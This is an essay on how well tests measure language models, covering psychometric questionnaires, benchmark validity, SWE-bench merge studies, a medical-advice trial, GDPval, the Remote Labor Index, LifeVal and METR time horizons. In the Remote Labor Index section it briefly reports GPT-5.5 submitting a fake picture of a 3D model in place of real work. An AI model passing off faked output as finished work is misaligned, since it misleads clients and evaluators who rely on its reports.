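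4. The trait itself may not exist in models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear whether models feel anything.
5. Researchers rarely check these points before they interpret a model's score.
6. So they should stop reading such scores as human traits, and should develop tests specific to AI.

This argument is convincing for personality questionnaires but less so for exams, because "solved 80 of these 100 equations" is true of anything that solved them. The difficulty begins when someone infers "mathematical ability" or "intelligence" from that score. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insight into what models can do, and object mainly to how people interpret the results.

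They also apply the objection to comparisons between models. The MMLU benchmark has about 14,000 questions, including 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A 10-point improvement in law therefore raises a model's overall score by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by only 0.2. Nobody has shown that performance in law is six times as good an indicator of general intelligence as performance in chemistry.

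Many studies give a model a personality test, find that its average scores don't differ significantly from people's, and treat this as evidence of a human-like personality. A model can hardly fail this comparison, because it can score like a typical person even if it ignores the statements. Personality tests include reversed items, such as "I tend to be quiet" for extraversion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the answers to these from 6, so a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. If half the items are reversed, its average is 3, and the same is true for any other answer it repeats. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

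In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues compare loadings for people and GPT-4. The item about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, and 0.25 when they gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. When scores are standardised, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. For GPT-4, the item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

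This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares 470 different people with one model tested 100 times. If one very consistent person took the test 100 times, their open-mindedness would hardly vary, so the differences between their scores would be mostly noise and the loadings would be low too. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

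Other ways of creating variation have given mixed results. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, by members of the same group, did not find the human five-factor structure in models' answers, and giving the models different personas did not produce measurement invariance. But Serapio-García and colleagues, who also used personas, found a personality test reliable and valid for eight of 18 models. The result may depend on which personas researchers choose.

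### Do models behave as their answers suggest?

Another way to check a questionnaire is to see whether its scores match relevant behaviour. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues applied standard human questionnaires to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) later examined whether such scores are informative in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a more realistic task.

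| Questionnaire | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Stereotyped wording |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | Whether white users were sent to better-off areas |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on moral dilemmas | Whether the advice favoured values such as fairness or authority |

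Most models kept at least 75% of their answers when the researchers changed the punctuation. When the researchers rephrased the items, models kept about 61% on average, but rewording also changes people's answers, and most models stayed within the human range. Reversing the order of the answer options hardly affects people, but models kept 62% of their answers. The effect of reversal varied widely. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism questionnaire.

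Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Across models, sexism scores correlated with racism scores at 0.47. Valuing authority correlated at 0.43 with "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and valuing fairness correlated at −0.37 with hostile sexism. From these correlations alone, a researcher might have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

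But the scores did not match the models' behaviour. Jung and colleagues expected each questionnaire to correlate positively with its task, but the correlations were either weakly positive or negative. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that showed more bias in the tasks tended to look less biased on the questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but often used words like "warm" in its letters for women. Larger models tended to get lower racism scores than smaller ones from the same family, yet showed more racial bias in their housing advice.

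The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This could also explain why the questionnaires agreed with one another, since a model that has learned to reject offensive statements will reject both sexist and racist ones. If so, the questionnaires measure how models react to offensive statements.

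The study used only one task per trait, and its models come from only a few families. If each model counts as one data point, a correlation among 17 models has to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three correlations between questionnaires did. The measure of sexist wording is also flawed. Its list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary grammar makes letters about women look more stereotyped. This raises every model's score, and it could change their order if some models use more pronouns than others. The housing measure doesn't have this problem, and it gave a negative correlation too.

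### Disadvantage without a common scale

To say that a model scores below a person of equal ability, a tester needs a common scale for the two. For a model *m* and a person *p*, the expected difference in their scores on one item is

X_m − X_p = (α_m − α_p) + (λ_m·ξ_m − λ_p·ξ_p).

If the loadings are equal, the first bracket is the model's disadvantage or advantage on that item, and the second reflects the real difference in the trait. A tester sees only the sum, so a difference of 15 points could be due entirely to the disadvantage, due entirely to ability, or the result of a large disadvantage that hides a greater ability. To separate the two, the tester needs at least some items known to work the same way for the model and for people, because without them the model's disadvantage relative to people has no definite size.

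A tester can still discover that a test is hiding an ability. Suppose that the tester gives the same model the same items with clearer instructions, which change the intercept from α to α′ but leave the ability and the loading alone. The expected change in the score is

(α′ + λ·ξ) − (α + λ·ξ) = α′ − α.

When a tester compares one model's scores with and without an obstacle, the trait being measured cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know its level or compare it with anyone else's. Experiments such as Lampinen's, which gave a model example sentences to match the practice people had, can therefore be informative without a common scale. They show that a particular obstacle was lowering the score and by how much, but not how much disadvantage remains once it is removed.

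### Useful predictions without a shared trait

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a human trait. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, if models with higher exam scores write better contracts, a law firm can use the scores to choose a model without deciding whether models "understand" law.

This objection is right, so Sühr and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out using human tests to make predictions about models. But somebody has to check those predictions on models, because a relation that holds in one population can fail in another. Shoe size, for example, predicts how well children read but not how well adults read. Similarly, evidence that bar exam results predict how well people work as lawyers doesn't show that they predict how well models do legal work. Jung and colleagues' results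 show that a relation can even reverse.

### Human abilities as a starting point

Another objection is that researchers have to start with the abilities they know best, which are human ones. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, but borrow the idea of an "investigative kind" from the philosopher Ali Boyle. A researcher can use human memory as a guide when looking for something similar in a model, without requiring all memory to work as ours does. Psychologists revised their own concepts in a similar way. In the 1970s they proposed that people have a "working memory" as well as a short-term memory, and they took until about the end of the 1990s to establish that the two are distinct but connected.

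Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a successful strategy because it isn't the human one. In their example, a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

Sühr and colleagues use measurement invariance, which requires models to answer as people do, only to decide whether a score can stand for the same trait in both groups. A failed check leaves open whether the model has the ability, so the requirement isn't chauvinistic in itself. Taking the failure as proof that the model lacks the ability would be the mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe.

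Their warning does apply to definitions. If a researcher defines an ability partly by its physical basis in the brain, no computer can have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. Defining personality partly by feelings raises a similar risk. Sühr and colleagues mostly avoid this risk by asking whether the human measurement model fits language models' answers, which an experiment can test.

### Benchmarks made for models

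Tests written for models often have the same problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
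| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition of what they measured. Some of the coding required judgment, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

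Bean and colleagues give an example of how a human exam can mismeasure models. AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. For people, this removes a distraction. But models used to struggle with arithmetic on large numbers, so their AIME scores could not predict how well they would do on the same kind of problem with less convenient numbers.

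They recommend testing unrelated skills separately, for example by checking whether a model can produce the required answer format before scoring its reasoning. They also suggest asking each question in several phrasings, which is rare in human exams.

Even a clear label may not describe what a benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly to each other than to a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. In some cases, rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same answer format than between benchmarks with the same label. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a benchmark for social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.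 Yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a benchmark may still put models in the right order even if nobody knows what its scores mean. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures. According to Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, when researchers built a new test set for it in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Other researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on a deliberately different set of noisy web images, and the ranking was the same again. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that scores don't carry over to other datasets.

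Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to the usual comparisons of language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same pictures, while each language model has its own training data and may have had more practice with a particular kind of test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured this effect across 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

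None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The new rankings also describe how good models become after practice, which is more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model than to someone who will use a chatbot as it is.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a further problem, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose models are ranked by the sum of their ranks on three tasks, with the lowest total first. If model A beats model B on the first two tasks and B beats A on the third, A comes first with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If two more models are added that do worse than both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third, A's total becomes 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's is still 5. B now comes first, although neither model's own results have changed.

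The case for rankings therefore holds for models that have had equal preparation on related tasks. It gives little support to comparing models with people, because nobody can give both the same training. A model that scores above the average law student on one exam may score below the average on another.

### What tests made for AI would need

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look for traits that explain how models differ and to build tests around them. One obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what a representative sample of models would be. When they wrote, a popular leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of the same few. Models also change so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may not suit the next.

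*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) also found that when researchers apply psychologists' factor models to benchmark scores, the main "ability" that emerges is often just a stand-in for the size of each language model. In Kearns's alternative, a language model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. On data from the same leaderboard, this approach predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method that did not separate size from ability.

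Researchers who test models have a large advantage over psychologists. They can give the same model a test thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, and they can change one word of the test or one part of the model's training and measure the effect on the score. Jung and colleagues recommend running such experiments on tasks close to real use, such as writing the reference letter, while still using psychological theory to decide what to look for.

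## How well do test scores predict performance at real work?

To check whether a test predicts performance at work, researchers need a model's test score and a judgement of the same model's work on the same or similar tasks from someone who would have to use it. Most studies with both found that the test score was higher. This difference has three possible causes.

The model may lack an ability that the job requires. The test may omit part of the job, so a model can do that part badly and still pass. Or the model may be able to do the job when it has the right information, but people and the model fail to exchange the information they need.

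The first two causes often occur together. A test that ignores documentation overstates the quality of a model's work only if the model also documents its code badly. The model may lack the ability to write good documentation, or it may not have been asked for any. Testers can find out which by asking for documentation and grading it.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports, checks a model's fix automatically with tests from the project's own developers. In practice, a developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads it and often asks for revisions before merging it into the main code.

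METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Each task had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. The model couldn't see the tests, but its code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one didn't do what the task asked. The submissions that had failed the tests had most of these problems about as often, so passing was a weak predictor of how well the rest of the job was done.

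Four passing submissions are a very small sample. Even if 30% of all passing submissions were ready to merge, a random sample of four would include none of them 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The verdict "not ready" also doesn't measure how much of the work the model had done. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a submission that had passed, and 42 minutes across all 15 submissions. The original developers took 78 minutes on average to do the tasks. METR's estimates are rough, were made by people who could see the finished human solution, and leave out the time needed to instruct the model. But they suggest that a model may produce useful drafts even when none of its submissions are ready to merge.

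METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better controls. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests that five models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked for faulty tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers which submissions came from models, and it mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged.

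The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these human fixes, so their decisions depended partly on taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

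The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes comes from only 47 fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The published figures imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their fixes before the adjustment for the human rate. The gap between the models' pass rate and their adjusted acceptance rate would remain across that margin of error, at about 16 points if the true human rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

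The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The opposite error, in which the tests reject a good fix, seems rare. When maintainers looked at fixes for 27 tasks that the program had failed, they found only one such case.

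Neither study let the models revise their work after review, which people usually do. METR says its results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. A fairer comparison would give both models and people the maintainers' comments, and measure how much of the maintainers' time each finished fix takes.

SWE-bench may overstate ability for other reasons too. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that contamination and faulty test design had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of the leading models' progress (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

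### Medical advice

The models in the coding studies worked alone. When a member of the public asks a chatbot about a symptom, the result also depends on what the person writes and how they understand the reply. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK.

Doctors wrote ten short medical cases. Participants imagined having the symptoms, named conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

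| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | about the same as people using a model |

GPT-4o's results show roughly where information was lost. With the full case, it named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but it did so in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. This 29-point drop happened largely because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 31 points. The models often suggested several conditions, and participants had no good way to choose between them.

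This is mainly a failure of people and models to work together, but the test also left out part of a doctor's job, because the written cases listed the relevant symptoms and a doctor has to ask for them. A model that asked better questions would have recovered some of the first loss. The models were also weak at choosing what action to take, and were right only 56.3% of the time even when given the whole case.

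When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so they were a poor substitute for people. The trial has a similar weakness because its participants weren't ill. Real patients can feel where the pain is, though they may be too frightened to describe it well. The three models tested date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details.

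### Two tests of paid work

In autumn 2025, two benchmarks of paid work gave very different impressions of the same generation of models. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), released in September, reported that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in a new benchmark.

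OpenAI chose occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP, and professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects from the freelancing website Upwork, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects from 23 fields |
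| Context | A written request, with reference files | A client's brief, with input files |
| Time a person needs | About 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) |
| Judging | Experts see a model's work and a professional's, and say which they prefer | People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work, with a professional's version as the standard |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (preferred or tied) | 2.5% |

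The kind of work probably explains more of the difference between GDPval and RLI than their shared features do. Both benchmarks supply the background in advance and compare the model's work with a professional's, so neither feature explains much. GDPval tasks typically end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing text or code. RLI projects use 72 file types and include 3D modelling, video and audio. For these, an agent has to operate graphical programs and see or hear whether the result is right, and visual perception is a known weakness of language models.

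Scores also depend on how the work is judged. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the model's even if both need corrections, but a client won't accept an animation with a scene missing. Longer projects also have more parts that can go wrong. If a model does each part of a job well enough 70% of the time, and the client needs every part, it will complete 49% of jobs with two parts (0.7²) and 3% of jobs with ten (0.7¹⁰). Scores can therefore differ widely even if the model does each part equally well. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to judge the same work both by expert preference and by whether a client would accept it.

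Scores on GDPval and RLI have since risen. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval. In July, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gave Claude Fable 5's RLI score as 16.1%. 新智元 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The comparison is uneven because the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the others up to $50. US export controls also interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest.

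The July tests also used a better scaffold. According to The Decoder, the agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first could then revise it. This feedback is close to what METR's coding agents lacked, though it came from a model and not the client. Because the models and the scaffold changed together, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed to the rise from 2.5%.

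The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with AI ones, which it calibrated on older models. The AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. An AI judge needs many of the same skills as the agent it is judging, so it's likely to miss the same problems.

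None of these scores measures the share of human work that AI can do, because each depends on which work the designers chose. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that benchmarks meant to track the most advanced models should not choose tasks by their share of GDP. Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and the best model scores 12%.

The scoring rule makes a similar difference when the tasks are an organisation's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index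 of capabilities, and found that none met the standard for an employee. Both results can be true, because work can meet most of the requirements and still need somebody to finish it.

### Everyday tasks

OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark released on 2 November 2026, covers tasks outside paid work, such as finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms. To choose the tasks, OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people which tasks they would most like a personal assistant to help with, according to *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The announcement gives results for 169 tasks.

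| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

The scores are averages of a "reward" that the announcement doesn't define and that may include partial credit, so Astra's 80.6% may not be the share of tasks it completed. According to 新智元's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), an article about the accompanying paper, GPT-5.2 was the only model that failed tasks because it ran out of tokens. Some of the 24-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 may therefore be due to GPT-5.4 not running out of tokens, rather than to greater ability.

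Astra scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the two differ by only 0.6 points on LifeVal, where GPT-5.6 at maximum effort does equally well for about half the cost. Perhaps the ability to work out new rules adds little to tasks such as finding a nursery. Or perhaps the remaining 20% of LifeVal consists largely of tasks that are faulty or that the graders mark too harshly, in which case no model could improve much further.

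Outsiders can't check LifeVal scores because OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or the grading code (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*). Two AI graders running on GPT-5.6 score the work. One checks whether the model completed the task, and the other gives zero for cheating. GPT-5.6 therefore grades its own work as well as its successor's, and the RLI results give reason for caution about AI graders in general. OpenAI has also used LifeVal to guide improvements to its models, so high scores may partly reflect improvements specific to this kind of test.

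LifeVal gives models a user's earlier conversations and stored personal details, so a model planning dinner can find out about an allergy. Scores fell sharply when the researchers removed background information from the tasks. This fits the Oxford trial, in which participants left out symptoms. A benchmark that includes the background may overstate how much help people get from a brief request to a chatbot that has no information about them, while one that leaves it out would understate how well the model can do the task.

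### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to translate benchmark scores into a quantity that means something at work. People first do each task, or experts estimate how long it would take them. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The formula can also give the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability *p*:

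*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 and 6 minutes when β is 0.6. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can safely hand the model every task shorter than an hour. According to a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), METR fitted the curve slightly wrongly until March 2026 because its software added a penalty that kept it from finding the best values of *h* and β.

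Another METR note (2026), by one of the method's main developers, lists its limits. The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can work by itself. The estimates are imprecise, with Claude Opus 4.5's horizon put at about 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Horizons also vary between fields. Most of METR's tasks involve software or research, and horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

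The time a task takes people may not be the right measure of its difficulty for AI everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model succeeded, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. 新智元 reports that the link between human time and difficulty for AI also did not hold on the Remote Labor Index.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and none requires a conversation with a person, so the time horizon can't capture the kind of failure seen in the Oxford trial. In the original 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Even the messier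 tasks were less messy than a typical research project.

The merge study shows how much a model's horizon can depend on how its work is judged. METR calculated each model's horizon twice, once from the automatic tests and once from the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon from tests | Horizon from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
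| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. GPT-5 comes second on the tests but ties for last when judged by maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. Only six of the ten pairs of models stay in the same order. The exact minutes are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but a company that chose a coding model by its test score could well have chosen the wrong one.

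METR's note treats the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six to seven months, as more reliable than the figure for any one model. A constant error in every horizon would leave that trend unchanged. But if models improve faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers, the trend will overstate progress. The merge study found weak evidence of this. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it became much smaller when METR included only the best models of their time. According to a progress report by METR (2026), models had nearly exhausted its longer set of tasks by February 2026, which makes the horizons of newer models harder to estimate.

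### Overstated results and understated ability

SWE-bench scores and the models' answers to the written medical cases overstated the results people would get in practice, but not necessarily the models' ability. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition when it had the whole case. Its score accurately measured its medical knowledge but was a poor forecast of how well people would do with its help.

The more realistic results may also understate ability. METR's coding agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments. On GDPval, models did better with more time to reason, more context or a better scaffold, so their ordinary scores understated their ability. The RLI's 2.5% may have been too low for the same reason. Researchers could check by running the October 2025 models in the July 2026 scaffold.

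The merge rate is the right measure for a maintainer deciding today whether to accept unedited code from an agent. Estimating what the same agent could do in a well-organised team requires knowing how many of the rejected fixes would have been accepted with a clear style guide or one round of comments. METR's merge study tried neither, so we don't know whether that would be most of them or only a few.

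## What do records of everyday use show about ability?

METR's merge study needed maintainers to review nearly 300 fixes by hand. AI companies already have records of millions of sessions in which people gave a model their own work and then used, corrected or abandoned the result. Nobody has to invent the tasks, and unlike exam questions, the requests are vaguely worded and missing background. But people choose which tasks to give a model, and it's often unclear from a record whether the work was good.

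### From conversations to statistics

A company begins by sampling sessions. For the first editions of the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic took each sample from a single week. The June 2026 edition draws on a small share of conversations every day. What people ask about varies by day. Personal conversations make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If a model is better at recipes than at tax, its overall success rate will depend on which days are sampled.

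The company then has to protect users' privacy. Deleting names isn't enough, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can identify someone without naming them. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without the identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title, and the system drops groups that contain too few people. Analysts see each group's title, such as "help with tax letters", and a count, but not the conversations.

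A model called a classifier also labels each session by answering fixed questions about it. For Anthropic's January 2026 edition, Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had and whether it succeeded.

To check a classifier, people can label a random sample of sessions without seeing its labels, then count how often their labels match the classifier's. This conflicts with privacy, because somebody has to read real conversations. A company can instead use invented conversations or ones that volunteers have donated, but the classifier may be more accurate on those than on ordinary ones.

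### OpenAI's studies of its own researchers

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, applies these methods to the company's own staff, who use coding agents throughout the day. A classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed, as a stand-in for difficulty. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

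The study excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and OpenAI left out of its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Tasks also counted as successes when a person had helped the agent. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months involved at least one human intervention.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with figures for tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

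| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so these figures don't continue the September series, and the September exclusions may not apply to them.

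Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, misreads the 25% as a 75% failure rate. The other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in. An intervention also doesn't always mean that the agent was failing. The researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted, or stopped an agent that would soon have corrected its own mistake.

Even so, 46% is lower than benchmarks would suggest. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, had a 50% time horizon of almost five hours. OpenAI's agents of October 2026 were probably more capable, yet they finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. The two organisations used different methods to estimate how long tasks take people, and METR's figure is very imprecise. But one would expect a lower success rate if real research tasks are messier than METR's and researchers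 often step in.

The September study also includes a sign of usefulness that doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers posted fewer requests over time in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had replaced it. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers would presumably have kept asking colleagues if the agents' answers had been useless, but these declines don't show how often the agents succeeded.

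### How a better agent can get a lower score

Suppose that an agent succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and that people give it equal numbers of each. If *w* is the share of easy tasks, its overall success rate is

*w* × (success on easy tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (success on hard tasks),

which is 40%. The agent then improves to 70% on easy tasks and 28% on hard ones. People notice and become more ambitious, so they now give it three hard tasks for each easy one.

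| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| After | 70% | 28% | 75% | 38.5% |

The agent has become better at every kind of task, but its overall success rate has fallen. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An analyst who knows the rates for each kind of task can avoid it by holding the mix of tasks constant. The improved agent would score 49% on the old mix, and the old agent would have scored 30% on the new one.

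A change in the mix of tasks can also make the agent appear to improve. Suppose it completes 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If people who gave it equal numbers of each learn to give it three easy tasks for each hard one, its overall success rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though it has become no better at either kind.

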